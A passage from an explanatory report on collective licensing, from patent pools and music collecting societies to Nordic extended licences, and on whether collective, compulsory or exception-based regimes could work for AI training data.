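The shift toward chain stitch patents didn't last. Merges (2015) reprints figures from Lampe and Moser showing 142 chain stitch and 123 lockstitch patents from 1857 to 1867, the year Howe's patent expired. From 1868 to 1876, there were 37 chain stitch and 157 lockstitch patents. Merges argues that the pool largely failed to control prices and that firms kept competing throughout its life.

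Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, studied pools in 20 American industries in the 1930s, when the government barely enforced antitrust law because it hoped cooperation would end the Depression. They compared patent categories that contained pooled patents with closely related categories that didn't, using 75,396 applications from 1921 to 1948. For each additional pooled patent in a category, applications fell by 14%. When they gave more weight to frequently cited patents, the fall was 11%, so the decline wasn't limited to trivial patents.

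Almost all of the decline came from technologies in which the pool combined firms that had competed. Kodak and Technicolor, for example, had each been working on a cheaper way to shoot colour films, and progress slowed after they pooled their patents in 1934. Outsiders filed about 97% of the patents in the study, so most of the lost invention was probably theirs. Once a pool formed, these outsiders faced a group of large firms that could sue together.

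These results come from unsupervised pools. One pool in the glass industry grew to more than 600 patents, covered 94% of American glass container production and set production quotas. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1945, and American companies formed few pools for the next half century.

### Digital video

In 1997 the Justice Department approved a pool for MPEG-2, the video compression standard used in DVDs and digital television. Dozens of patents covered the standard, and although each owner had promised reasonable terms, the engineers worried that the combined fees would be too high. The cable industry's research body and several patent owners put up $3 million to found MPEG LA, a company that sells one licence to all the patents.

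The Justice Department's conditions closely matched Lerner and Tirole's later theory. An independent lawyer had to confirm that each patent was essential, any owner of an essential patent could join, and members could still license separately. The licence fee fell from $4 to $2.50 per device, although the number of patent families had grown from 25 to 118. Members divide the income according to how many essential patents they own. This avoids arguments about what each patent is worth, but it discourages owners of the most valuable patents from joining.

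Lucent stayed out of the pool because it thought two of its patents were worth more than the pool would pay, but manufacturers mostly refused to pay Lucent more per patent than the pool charged. They may have taken the pool's price as a sign of what such patents were worth. *Patent Pool Outsiders*, which draws on interviews with lawyers and executives, describes a similar pattern in other industries. A pool's published price can limit what owners outside it are able to demand, so the pool may weaken holdouts even if some owners never join.

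*Collaborative Promotion of Technology Standards and the Impact on Innovation* (Vakili, 2016) studied seven pools formed between 1997 and 2004, including MPEG-2. Follow-on inventions based on the standards increased by about 14% on average. Start-ups that specialised in the technology gained most, while large manufacturers shifted towards making products. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pools, and MPEG LA supplied some of the data. But the contrast with the 1930s suggests that a pool's rules matter more than whether a pool exists. *A Tale of Two Standards* supports this by comparing two successive sets of optical disc pools, which were organised differently and appear to have had very different effects.

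Pools also reduce the cost of negotiating licences. *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Patent Pools*, by Mattioli and Merges, estimates that separate licences for the MPEG audio standard would have cost $600 million to negotiate, compared with $7.8 million for the pool, according to the patent law blog Written Description (2016). Pool administrators supplied cost figures and, according to the blog, may not be neutral. The estimate may also overstate the saving, since manufacturers facing a $600 million bill would probably have skipped many of the licences, as biologists did with research tools.

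The pool model had succeeded before, but it broke down for HEVC, a later video standard. Patent owners split into three rival pools, and some joined none. Each pool lowered the cost of its own patents, but manufacturers who needed all three again faced separate monopolists. Several large technology companies backed AV1, a royalty-free alternative, partly to escape this fragmented licensing.

### Medicines for poor countries

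The global health agency Unitaid set up the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010. Unlike MPEG LA, the pool is a non-profit that asks drug companies for licences one at a time and passes them on to makers of generic drugs, who may sell only in listed countries, mostly low- and middle-income ones. This helps when a pill combines several companies' inventions. The standard HIV treatment contains three drugs, and Gilead and ViiV, which held patents on two of them, both gave licences. By 2017 generic manufacturers had agreed to supply the combined pill for about $75 per patient per year.

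Galasso and Schankerman, whose study of invalidated patents appears above, also found that generic companies took many more licences as soon as a patent entered this pool, but sales rose much less. Each licence covers many countries, and the manufacturer may never supply most of them. The drug companies gave up little by joining, because they earned most of their income in richer countries that the licences left out. Like the free licences for Golden Rice, the pool is weak evidence that owners will cooperate when a lot of money is at stake.

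### How a song earns 90 cents

Collecting societies deal with far more owners than patent pools do. The two largest American societies for songwriters are ASCAP, founded in 1914, and BMI, which broadcasters founded in 1939. They license public performances, such as radio broadcasts and music in bars.

A songwriter and a music publisher join a collecting society, list their songs and each party's share, and let the society license performances on their behalf. The society sells radio stations, television networks, concert halls and bars a blanket licence, which covers every song in its repertoire for one fee. A radio station typically pays a percentage of its revenue, and a bar pays a fee based on factors such as its size. The society uses digital monitoring, broadcasters' logs and samples to find out which songs were played. It deducts its costs and divides the rest, normally half to the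 writers and half to their publishers.

Suppose a radio station with revenue of $2 million pays a society 2%, or $40,000. The society keeps a tenth for its costs and distributes the other $36,000. If the station played the society's songs 40,000 times that year, each play earns 90 cents. For the pop song with three writers and three publishers, each of the six receives 15 cents. Real formulas combine income from many stations and give some performances extra weight. In this example, though, arranging a single licence at the $50 assumed earlier would use up the income from about 56 plays, so nobody would negotiate these permissions individually.

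Separate fees discourage a station from playing more music, whereas a station with a blanket licence can play another of the society's songs at no extra cost. But this makes it harder for a songwriter outside the society to compete, because the station would have to pay extra for that writer's songs.

### BMI v. CBS

ASCAP had almost all the popular songs of the day, which gave it power over broadcasters. It demanded much higher fees from 1941, and most radio stations refused to play its songs for about ten months. They instead played BMI's small catalogue and songs whose copyright had expired, such as Stephen Foster's. Listeners evidently accepted these substitutes for a while, and ASCAP settled for less than it had wanted.

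The Justice Department sued both societies under antitrust law and settled with them in 1941. Amended versions of those settlements, called consent decrees, are still in force. They require the societies to offer a licence to anyone who asks and to charge similar users similar fees. Members keep the right to license their own songs directly. If a society and a user can't agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets a reasonable one, and the user may play the music in the meantime. This means neither society can hold out for a higher price by refusing permission.

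The television network CBS wanted to pay only for the songs it used, and argued that the blanket licences sold by ASCAP and BMI were illegal price-fixing. By then ASCAP had about 22,000 members and three million songs, and BMI had about a million songs. An appeal court agreed with CBS, but in *BMI v. CBS* (1979) the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by eight votes to one. Justice Byron White wrote that thousands of individual negotiations were "a virtual impossibility" and that the blanket licence was, to some extent, a different product from the songs in it. He concluded that courts should weigh its benefits against its harm to competition and not treat it as automatically unlawful.

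When the case returned to the appeal court, CBS lost because it hadn't shown that it couldn't get licences directly from songwriters and publishers. This is close to Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, since the members' freedom to license independently limited what the societies could charge. That limit later became more effective. DMX, which supplied background music to shops and restaurants, signed direct licences with hundreds of publishers, and in 2012 the appeal court upheld rulings that reduced its blanket fees to reflect those licences.

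Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the blanket fee was the same however little music a network used, so CBS would save nothing by buying a few songs directly. His worry was reasonable in 1979, and the DMX rulings in effect addressed it.

### What the middleman costs

Judges don't always agree on what fee is reasonable. In 2014 one New York judge set ASCAP's rate for the internet radio service Pandora at 1.85% of revenue, although ASCAP had asked for as much as 3%. A year later another judge set BMI's rate for the same service at 2.5%. The two repertoires were similar in size, and both cases involved years of expert evidence.

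Running costs are moderate. ASCAP, a non-profit, reported revenue of $1.8 billion for 2024 and says it spends about 10% on operations. BMI gave up its non-profit model in 2022 and said it aimed to keep 15% to cover costs and a profit. An investment firm bought it in 2024. Songwriters can leave for another society, but the antitrust decrees that govern ASCAP and BMI were designed mainly to protect the businesses that play music, not to control how much of the money reaches songwriters.

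Collecting royalties is easier than finding the people who are owed them. In 2018 Congress created a statutory licence that lets streaming services copy any song for a fee set by a panel of judges. The Mechanical Licensing Collective has collected and distributed those fees since 2021. The streaming services pay the collective's running costs, budgeted at $28.5 million for the first year, so it deducts nothing from royalties.

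In February 2021, streaming services paid the Mechanical Licensing Collective about $424 million in old royalties that they hadn't been able to match to song owners. When a record company delivers a recording to Spotify, the file identifies the recording but may not name the song's writers or publishers. Writers also disagree about their shares, and many never register their songs. The collective has since matched the large majority of current royalties, but it can match a song only if somebody has entered it in the database.

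If the collective can't find an owner after about three years, the law allows it to divide the unclaimed money among known publishers by market share. The largest publishers would receive most of it, and publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the collective's board. The law requires the board to look for owners and publish its data, but the publishers who supervise the search can profit when it fails. Google's rejected settlement would have avoided this problem by giving unclaimed money to charity.

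### Licensing works by people who never joined

A voluntary society can't license works by people who haven't joined. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden solved this in the early 1960s with the extended collective licence, first used for broadcasting. A society that represents a substantial number of authors of one kind of work negotiates a contract with a user, such as a broadcaster. The law then applies the same contract to similar works by authors outside the society. Those authors can claim payment on the same terms and, as Gervais and Finlay note, can usually opt out.

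Suppose a Swedish broadcaster wants to read out a poem whose author has died and left no known heirs. The contract covers the poem, so the broadcaster pays the collecting society and goes ahead. If heirs turn up, they have a claim against the society but can't sue the broadcaster.

Norway has used this method to put books online, which Judge Chin wouldn't let Google do in the United States. The National Library made an agreement with Kopinor, which represents authors' and publishers' associations, covering books published before 2001 and readers in Norway. The library pays a fixed rate of about a third of a krone per page per year, and copyright owners can withdraw their books. Roughly 250,000 titles became available, including orphan works. Norway's legislature had decided who looks after such works, as Judge Chin said Congress should.

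Opt-out licensing relies on owners knowing that their work will be licensed unless they object. In 2012 France let a society license the digital publication of out-of-print books from the twentieth century unless the author objected within six months after the book appeared on a public list. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the scheme because the law didn't ensure that each author would be told. The EU's 2019 directive now lets member states use extended licences, but only where getting individual permission is so impractical that a deal is unlikely. The society must be representative, and owners must be able to opt out easily at any time.

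Some people in the licensing business oppose even extended licences. In the Kernochan Center's *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing* (2025), Roy Kaufman of the Copyright Clearance Center argues that international law permits exceptions to an author's consent only where the market has failed. His employer sells voluntary licences, so an extended licence could replace some of its business. But the Nordic societies' contracts do cover cases of market failure, since nobody can buy permission from an owner who can't be found.

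### The conditions for success

| Body | Who licensed together | What it counts | What limits the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing machine pool | Four owners | Machines | Very little |
| MPEG-2 pool | Companies and a university with essential patents | Devices | Conditions set by the Justice Department |
| ASCAP and BMI | Songwriters and publishers who join | Performances | Consent decrees and judges |
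| Mechanical Licensing Collective | All owners of songs, by law | Streams and downloads | A panel of judges |
| Norway's online library | Authors and publishers, including non-members | Pages | Negotiation with a public library |

Collective licensing can work with a large number of owners. ASCAP now has about a million members, many times more than in 1979, and can add another cheaply because songwriters register themselves in the hope of being paid. Patent pools have far fewer members, but each has lawyers and a reason to haggle. Owners must either be few or have a body they trust to represent them. An extended licence still requires such a body, because it has no legal basis until a society represents enough of the owners.

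These bodies also need a count that is related to what each owner contributes. Radio plays of a song are a good unit because each play takes airtime that another song could have filled. Even precise counts aren't enough unless the records also identify the owner, as the matching problem at the Mechanical Licensing Collective shows. Where nobody can trace individual uses, Nordic societies often spend part of the money on grants and other collective purposes, which supports authors in general but doesn't pay each one for the use of their work.

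The licence must also suit many users with little change. MPEG-2 had a published standard, so everyone who made a compatible device needed the same patents. Even so, computer manufacturers resisted paying a $4 fee for one of a computer's many features, and seven members of the pool sued Compaq and Dell. In *Keynote Address* (Armstrong, 2025), the head of the Copyright Clearance Center says that designing a new collective licence takes a year or more, because owners and users have to agree on what it covers. She adds that some newcomers to the business disappear within two years.

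Finally, somebody has to restrain the body's market power. The restraint can come from antitrust authorities, a judge who sets fees, or members' freedom to sell alone, but the unsupervised pools of the 1930s show the danger of having none. Supervising only some societies leaves a gap. SESAC and Global Music Rights, two smaller American societies that license performances, aren't subject to the consent decrees that bind ASCAP and BMI. Many songs have writers who belong to different societies, so a cautious radio station buys a blanket licence from all four. Each licence covers many owners, but the societies set their fees separately, so the problem Cournot described with copper and zinc recurs among them.

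## Would a collective licence, a compulsory licence or an exception work for training data?

Collecting societies already sell AI licences, but most of these let a company's staff use articles in AI tools and don't cover training a general model. A society can license only the rights its members have given it, and authors who agreed to photocopying years ago didn't agree to training. Governments could go further with a compulsory licence, which would make owners license their works for a fee, or an exception that lets developers train on works without permission or payment.

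### What the societies sell

In 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center added AI use to the annual licence it sells to businesses. Employees may be copying an article when they put it into a prompt, as Gervais and Finlay point out, and the licence covers this use. A chemist can give a journal paper to the company's internal AI system and ask for a summary, but the company cannot sell that system to outsiders. VG Wort, the German society for authors and publishers, has offered companies similar rights since 2025. Australia's Copyright Agency has extended its business licence to cover staff who use articles in AI tools.

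The Copyright Clearance Center announced a separate licence in 2025 for training AI systems that people outside the licensed organisation will use, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced a training licence too. Both depend on copyright owners agreeing to take part. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025) argue in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* that collective licensing can serve both copyright and AI. Huss-Ekerhult heads the international federation of the text and image societies that would do the licensing.

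In September 2025, STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. Its first customer was Songfox, a start-up that lets fans make songs and cover versions. The licence allows training, but STIM's members own songs, not recordings, so a developer that wants to train on recordings must also deal with the record companies.

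The Nordic countries have a further option, because their extended collective licences can cover authors who never joined a collecting society. Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, considers applying them to AI. This could suit Swedish newspapers or Norwegian books, where a society already represents many of the authors. A society that represents a substantial share of the people who write product reviews would be much harder to find. Even for professional works, collective licensing for AI training is scarce so far. A 2025 EU Council questionnaire, quoted in *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, found that it "remains rare in the EU".

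Website owners have a newer scheme called Really Simple Licensing (RSL), whose first full version appeared in December 2025. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of terms. The owner can allow free crawling, ask for credit, or set a price for each crawl or each answer that uses the page. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for all its members together, much as ASCAP does for songwriters. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among the early supporters, but no major AI company had agreed to honour the terms when the standard appeared.

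| Body | What it licenses | Who has signed | Training a general model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Clearance Center, business licence | Works from participating publishers | Companies, for internal use | No |
| VG Wort and Copyright Agency | Members' published works | Companies, for internal use | No |
| Copyright Clearance Center and Copyright Licensing Agency, training licences | Works whose owners take part | No major developer publicly known | Yes, on those works |
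| STIM | Songs by participating members | Songfox | No, music only |
| RSL Collective | Members' web pages and other works | Many publishers, but no major developer at launch | Yes, if the owner's terms allow it |

A developer that bought every licence in the table would still have permission for only a small part of the web, and might not have the files. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright professor at Berkeley, said in a November 2025 keynote that the Copyright Clearance Center and similar bodies probably lack the rights to license at the necessary scale and don't hold the data, which is why developers deal with publishers instead (Samuelson 2025, *Generative AI*). Sag also doubts that the Center has a mandate from copyright owners.

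### Whom would a society pay?

ASCAP can pay songwriters because it has data on which songs people played. Sag notes that it also avoids tiny payments by sending nothing to members owed less than $100 if they are paid by cheque, or $1 if they are paid by direct deposit. He imagines a "Large Language Model Rights Association" that tries to do the same for training data. Nobody can reliably tell which books or posts shaped a chatbot's answer, so the association could only divide its money equally among everyone with a possible claim. Most shares would cost more to send than they were worth. Sag concludes that the association would operate more like a tax than like any collective licence in the United States today.

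Suppose developers paid $2 billion a year into such a fund and the works belonged to 100 million people. Equal shares would be $20 each, less than the roughly $31 a book that it cost to find owners and handle claims in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The fund could instead pay by length. If the training data had 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3's did, a forum post of 500 tokens would earn about seven cents and a book of 100,000 tokens about $13. A newspaper archive of a billion tokens would earn about $133,000 a year. News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI, though partly for other things. A publisher in that position would have no reason to join a voluntary scheme on these terms.

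Software can estimate how much a particular work influenced a model's answer. The most reliable test would be to train the model twice, with and without the work, and compare the answers, but this is too expensive to do for every work. Researchers instead estimate mathematically how an answer would change if one document counted for slightly more in training. These estimates are approximate and require a lot of computation for large models. They are more practical for a music generator trained on a limited catalogue, and STIM requires its licensees to use tracing software from Sureel. But songwriters can't easily check the software's results, because that would require retraining the model.

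Peukert hopes that a training-data version of YouTube's Content ID could eventually divide the money, though he accepts that tracking individual items is unrealistic for now. But a collecting society doesn't need exact tracking. Many European countries charge a levy on blank media and recording devices to compensate owners for private copying, and societies divide the money using sales figures and surveys. A fund for training data could pay by category, give grants, or hold a lottery in which a few small owners receive a worthwhile sum instead of millions receiving pennies. These methods solve the tracking problem only if the aim is to support authors in general, because they don't pay each author for the use of a particular work, which is what most people expect from a licence.

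Paying creators a flat share of AI revenue can also lead a platform to replace their work with AI. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform like Shutterstock, which sells photographs and also sells pictures from an AI trained on them. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep photographs cheap enough to sell, because photographers who sell nothing will leave with their data. If it must share AI revenue with them, it can raise the price of photographs and shift customers to the AI pictures. The weaker of the model's two creators then sells nothing and stays only to supply data. Both creators earn more than before, but customers pay more. When the platform weights payments by each creator's contribution to the AI's quality, a displaced creator who contributes little may earn too little to stay.

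In the model, creators have bargaining power because they can leave the platform. A blogger whose posts are already in Common Crawl lacks that power, so the result applies better to photo agencies than to the web.

### Samuelson's assessment

In 2026 Samuelson published a fuller study of collective licensing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to its introduction, *At the boundary* by Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026), she found that large publishers may be able to negotiate licences for training data, but individual authors face such high transaction costs that collective licensing isn't feasible without some intervention. She also found legal, economic and practical problems with both remuneration set by statute and levies on commercial products.

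In an earlier talk, Samuelson explained several problems with licensing training data. It isn't clear whether a publisher or an author should get the money under a contract signed before anyone thought of training. Outside music, few collecting societies could handle the payments. Nobody knows how much each work adds to a general model's value, so a fee would be hard to set. Samuelson predicted that "transaction costs would likely swamp payouts". She also warned that a licensing mandate could keep new firms out, and that established firms "would be happy to have the ladder pulled up behind them". Some developers might move their training to countries that require no licence.

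Earlier American attempts didn't go well either. After Judge Chin rejected the Google Books settlement, the Copyright Office proposed a collective licence for digitised books, and the great majority of responses were negative. In 1992 Congress put a levy on digital audio recorders to compensate the music business for home taping. The computer industry persuaded Congress to leave out hard drives, and a few years later MP3 players escaped the levy because they stored music on computer-style memory. Developers could avoid a levy on AI training in a similar way by switching to synthetic text or training a model on another model's answers.

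### Peukert's model

Peukert reaches a more favourable view of compulsory payment. His study for the European Parliament compares four policies by adding up their benefits to users, AI firms and creators and subtracting the costs. The starting point is how much users value AI, which he calls A:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The exponent γ determines how badly missing works hurt. The last term measures freshness, where μ is the amount of new work divided by the amount needed to replace works that go out of date, capped at 1. The exponent m represents how much users care about freshness.

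The policies affect different parts of the formula. An exception makes all works available to developers, so σ is 1, but it pays creators nothing, and some stop producing. An opt-out also lowers σ. In a licensing market, owners must opt in, and they negotiate a royalty. A statutory licence makes all works available, and a public authority sets the royalty. The authority's best choice is the lowest royalty that brings μ back to 1, because anything higher raises prices without improving the AI.

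Peukert then puts numbers into his model. When the photo site Unsplash released pictures for commercial AI research, uploads by the affected photographers fell by about 21% relative to others. With m at 0.5, that drop lowers A, the value of AI to users, by about 11%. The total benefit depends on the square of A, so it falls by about a fifth. For administrative costs, he uses 10.1% of collections, the average across the European societies whose accounts he could obtain.

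| Policy | Works available | Royalty | Total benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Just enough to keep new work coming | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Only those whose owners opt in | Negotiated with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Exception without opt-out | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | All except those withdrawn | None | $73.9 billion |

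These figures are in dollars because the estimate of what AI is worth to people comes from American surveys. Peukert describes them as illustrations, not policy advice, and has published a website where readers can change the assumptions.

Transaction costs explain only a small part of the statutory licence's advantage. The licensing market falls $14.2 billion short of the statutory licence, and higher administrative costs account for about $3.5 billion of that. Most of the rest comes from high prices. In the licensing market, creators earn $32.2 billion after costs while AI firms keep $1.3 billion, and users are about $42 billion worse off than under the statutory licence. Few owners stay out, since under the study's own formula for opting in, a 3% royalty would be enough to bring in about 99% of creators.

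We can therefore learn little about an anticommons from the model. It has a single royalty for all creators, so it leaves out the stacking of separate fees, and it doesn't treat owners nobody can find differently from other owners. Real licensing of scattered works could go worse than in the table because most small owners would never sign. Licensing of replaceable works could go better because competing owners can't collectively demand nearly all of an AI firm's sales.

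Even the statutory royalty takes roughly half of sales, with creators receiving about $2.2 billion and AI firms keeping $2.3 billion. Peukert calls it modest because users gain almost $97 billion. His calibration assumes American AI revenue of only about $2.25 billion a year without a royalty. The industry has grown enormously since, so the same payments would now take a much smaller share of sales.

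### When the ranking flips

If users cared nothing about fresh material, m would be zero. A plain exception would then be best, since it opens every work without royalties or paperwork. Peukert says the best royalty also moves towards zero when administration is expensive or when AI firms face little competition, because such firms already charge high prices and a royalty raises them further. Setting the royalty slightly too high does little damage, but setting it too low leaves new work underfunded, so he advises regulators to err upwards.

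The 10.1% figure for administration may not apply to AI training data. It comes mostly from societies that license music and photocopying, and these societies have members, catalogues and some record of use. A fund that had to find millions of bloggers could spend far more than a tenth of its income on administration.

The penalty for opt-outs is also questionable. Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so withdrawing 2% of works makes AI almost 6% less valuable. He derived γ from how pictures in LAION-5B are spread across subjects. For text, Fan and colleagues' small models did as well on general tests when trained without the pages of owners who objected. The experiment didn't measure what customers would pay, but it suggests that opt-outs harm general language models much less than the last row of the table implies.

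The evidence that creators will produce less comes mainly from photo sites. Peukert also cites the decline of Stack Overflow, where programmers answered one another's questions until many began asking ChatGPT instead. Most of them weren't paid, so a royalty might not bring them back. Payment is a better remedy for a photographer who has stopped uploading because AI companies use the pictures for free.

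### Paying creators too little

*Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) predicts that owners will charge too little, whereas economists who worry about an anticommons expect them to charge too much. In the paper's game, many creators decide how much effort to put into their work, and one AI developer buys and combines it all. Although creators own strong rights and bargaining costs nothing, the quality of the AI's output is exactly half of what would be best for society.

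A simplified example shows how a single buyer can have this effect. Suppose each extra unit of quality is worth $10 to the developer. The first unit costs a novelist $1 to produce, the second $2, and so on, so it would be worth producing ten. The developer offers the same price for every unit. At $10 it would get all ten but make no profit. Its profit is highest at $5, when it gets five.

The price falls further when works are similar. If a thousand people write recipes for the same soup, each sale reveals part of what the others have to sell. In the model, creators with original ideas cut their effort furthest below the level that would be best for society. Farboodi and colleagues expect the loss of original work to eventually damage the AI as well, though they call that part of the analysis preliminary.

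Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary like ASCAP that bargains for all the creators. It would charge developers a high fixed fee for access and a low price for additional data, and use some of the money to reward originality. The low price would encourage developers to use more works, but the fixed fee would hurt a start-up much more than Google unless the intermediary adjusted it to the buyer's size. Someone would also have to score originality across millions of works. Members with ordinary works might vote to abolish the reward for originality, so Farboodi and colleagues consider giving more votes to creators whose work is unusual.

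The model has only one buyer. If several developers competed for the same recipes, the price would rise and the case for the intermediary would weaken. But the model shows that making rights easy to trade may not be enough to get small creators paid, because each creator's work, like the web pages in the earlier examples, is too easy to replace.

### Compulsory payment in practice

In December 2025 a committee of India's industry department proposed a mandatory blanket licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners couldn't refuse. Once a developer began to earn money from its model, it would pay a percentage of its revenue to a central non-profit, which would distribute the royalties through societies for each kind of work. People outside those societies could register to be paid. Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body and a member of the committee,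 asked for an exception instead.

Open Future, a European think tank, proposed a similar plan in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (10 November 2026). Any company that sells access to an AI model in the EU would pay part of its EU revenue into one fund if it trained the model on publicly available content. The company would owe the money wherever it trained the model, which would remove the incentive to move training abroad. In return, owners could no longer opt out under Article 4. Most of the fund would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects such as Wikipedia.

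Developers would owe nothing for research, and nothing for an open-source model until somebody sold access to it. A percentage of revenue is also better for small firms than a fixed bill, as the earlier writing-assistant example showed. The French developer Mistral had called for a European levy earlier in 2026, and Open Future consulted Mistral and the image company Black Forest Labs.

Open Future hasn't settled the percentage, the line between open and commercial models, or the size of each group's share. Its plan also excludes paywalled content so that owners can still license it separately. A newspaper that wanted more than its share of the fund would have a reason to put its pages behind a paywall, and the open web could shrink.

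*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for Britain. Commercial training without a licence would be infringement, and developers could get a licence by bargaining with owners or by paying a levy. The levy would apply to major training runs and to heavy use of finished models, and an independent trust would distribute the money. A charge on training would be due before the developer had any income from the model, so the definition of "major" would determine how many start-ups it affected.

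Ponton's trust comes from American bankruptcy law, where the best-known examples were used by bankrupt asbestos companies. The company pays into the trust, and a court sends all present and future claims there instead of letting people sue the company. This suits a developer that has already copied millions of works, because owners can be paid later and an owner who can't be found can't stop the business. But a trust for past copying doesn't settle how much the developer should pay in, and it doesn't give permission for new training.

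The law professor Kristelia García proposes a less interventionist compulsory licence, which would begin only when an owner has licensed its content exclusively to one AI company for about six months. Everyone else could then license that content at a statutory rate slightly below what the owner would get in a good private deal. The aim is to encourage owners to sell to several buyers, which would avoid the compulsory licence. Start-ups would gain access to archives that rich rivals had licensed exclusively, but Radsch found very few exclusive deals, so the licence might rarely apply.

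Another limited proposal would cover content only if it has proven value for training, its owners are likely to withdraw it if nobody pays, and transaction costs have prevented ordinary bargaining. The licence would offer a standard price, and owners could opt out. Independent technical blogs and specialist forums might qualify, but big newspapers and government documents would not. This would avoid paying people for content they would have published anyway. But a regulator would have to decide which of millions of sites were really about to withdraw their content, and some owners might lock their pages to qualify.

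International copyright law limits all of the compulsory schemes. The Berne Convention allows exceptions only in "certain special cases", and they must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Wolters Kluwer's post argues that a licence limited to copying for training has the best chance of meeting these conditions, but it wouldn't protect a developer whose model later reproduces a song lyric. A licence that covered such outputs would be more useful, but it would be more likely to fail because the outputs could compete with the original works. Taking away authors' right to refuse also makes it harder to avoid unreasonable harm to their interests, even if the pay is good. The post also cites the scholar Martin Senftleben, who argues that payment at the training stage comes too early and may discourage innovation.

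### Wait for the market?

In its May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said government intervention would be premature and voluntary licensing should have time to develop. It suggested considering a targeted remedy, such as an extended collective licence, if the market failed for a particular kind of work. Australia's government rejected a text and data mining exception in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to look at paid collective licensing.

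The European Parliament also preferred voluntary agreements in a resolution of 10 March 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer, it called for collective licences in each sector and asked the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs. It also wanted developers to disclose their training data, with a presumption of infringement against those that didn't. The resolution doesn't bind the European Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation of this kind. A presumption of infringement would help small rights holders who can't prove what a company copied. It would also mean developers had to keep records to stay in business, which is easiest for large firms.

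The drawback of waiting is that developers continue to train while the licensing market develops, but it also gives courts time to decide whether American developers need licences at all. If training is fair use, few developers will pay a collecting society for permission they already have. A voluntary scheme is therefore weakest where the law favours developers. A compulsory scheme can raise money however the courts rule on fair use, provided that the legislature creates a separate duty to pay.

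Owners who bargain together also risk breaking antitrust law. Under *BMI v. CBS*, courts can weigh the benefits of a blanket licence against its harm to competition, but a group that agreed to withhold its works until a developer paid could still face a boycott claim. The joint 72-hour block that Anthony Katsur proposed to publishers carries that risk. The Copyright Office asked the Justice Department for guidance on whether an antitrust exemption would help, and the White House has asked Congress to consider allowing collective bargaining. An earlier bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have let many news publishers negotiate jointly with large platforms. A Senate committee approved it in 2022, but it never became law.

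An exemption would help small publishers afford a negotiator. It would also let owners of interchangeable works stop competing on price, which raises developers' costs, as calculated earlier. The safeguards that worked for MPEG-2 and ASCAP, such as members' freedom to license on their own, would reduce that risk.

### Could AI agents make the deals?

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* proposes software agents that would reduce transaction costs without a collecting society or a levy. Some deals need no negotiation, such as those made through a service Cloudflare has been testing since July 2025, which lets a website charge crawlers a fixed price per page. At a tenth of a cent each, a billion pages would cost $1 million, compared with $50 billion at the $50 per licence assumed earlier.

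Agents could also make complicated contracts cheaper, such as one that pays nobody unless everybody signs. That contract would have let the dialect tool go ahead with three owners, but not with nine.

Faster bargaining doesn't change what rights holders want. Agents for thirty indispensable journals will still set thirty separate fees, and a novelist who refuses to license to AI companies can instruct an agent to reject every request.

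Ownership is the larger obstacle. An agent can only sell rights that its client has, and a person who runs a website may not own the posts on it. An automatic market would attract false claimants, as Content ID did, unless someone checked who owned the rights. AI could make those checks faster, as the ARROW system did for library books. But it can't help get an answer from an author who has died, or from a reviewer who never set up an agent. Agents are most promising for mid-market sellers, such as specialist publishers and photographers, who know what they own and have enough of it to be worth selling.

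### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Can an owner still refuse? | Cost of clearing rights | Who gets paid | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Yes | Low for members' works, unchanged for others | Members | One contract, but an incomplete collection |
| Extended collective licence | By opting out | Low where a representative society exists | Members, and others who claim | Wider access at the society's price |
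| Statutory licence or levy | Usually not | Low for developers, high for whoever distributes the money | Everyone the fund can identify | Depends on whether the charge grows with revenue |
| Exception with opt-out | By opting out | The cost of finding and obeying refusals | Nobody | Free use of most of the web, but closed archives still cost money |
| Exception without opt-out | No | Almost none | Nobody | The cheapest rule for works they can already reach |

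For scattered web pages, the choice is between an exception and a levy. A voluntary licence can't reach enough owners, and nobody has shown how a licensing body could pay most of them sensibly. Exceptions are simpler and cost newcomers the least. The case for a levy depends on whether the money would keep people writing, or on the view that companies should share what they earn from other people's work. Owners of professional books, music and photographs are easier to identify, so voluntary collective licensing has a much better chance there.

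### Claims that remain after copyright

All of these remedies deal with copyright. A society of authors cannot waive the privacy rights of the people its members write about, or license a singer's voice for imitation. In the invented Reddit thread, India's blanket licence would cover the forty commenters' posts and the newspaper's paragraphs. Reddit could still block the developer's crawler, and the tenant whose illness was discussed would still have rights under the GDPR if it applied to the data.

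One statutory licence could replace the four that the pop song needs from the music publishers and the record company. But it might not protect the AI company from a claim like Midler's if the company sold an imitation of the singer's voice.

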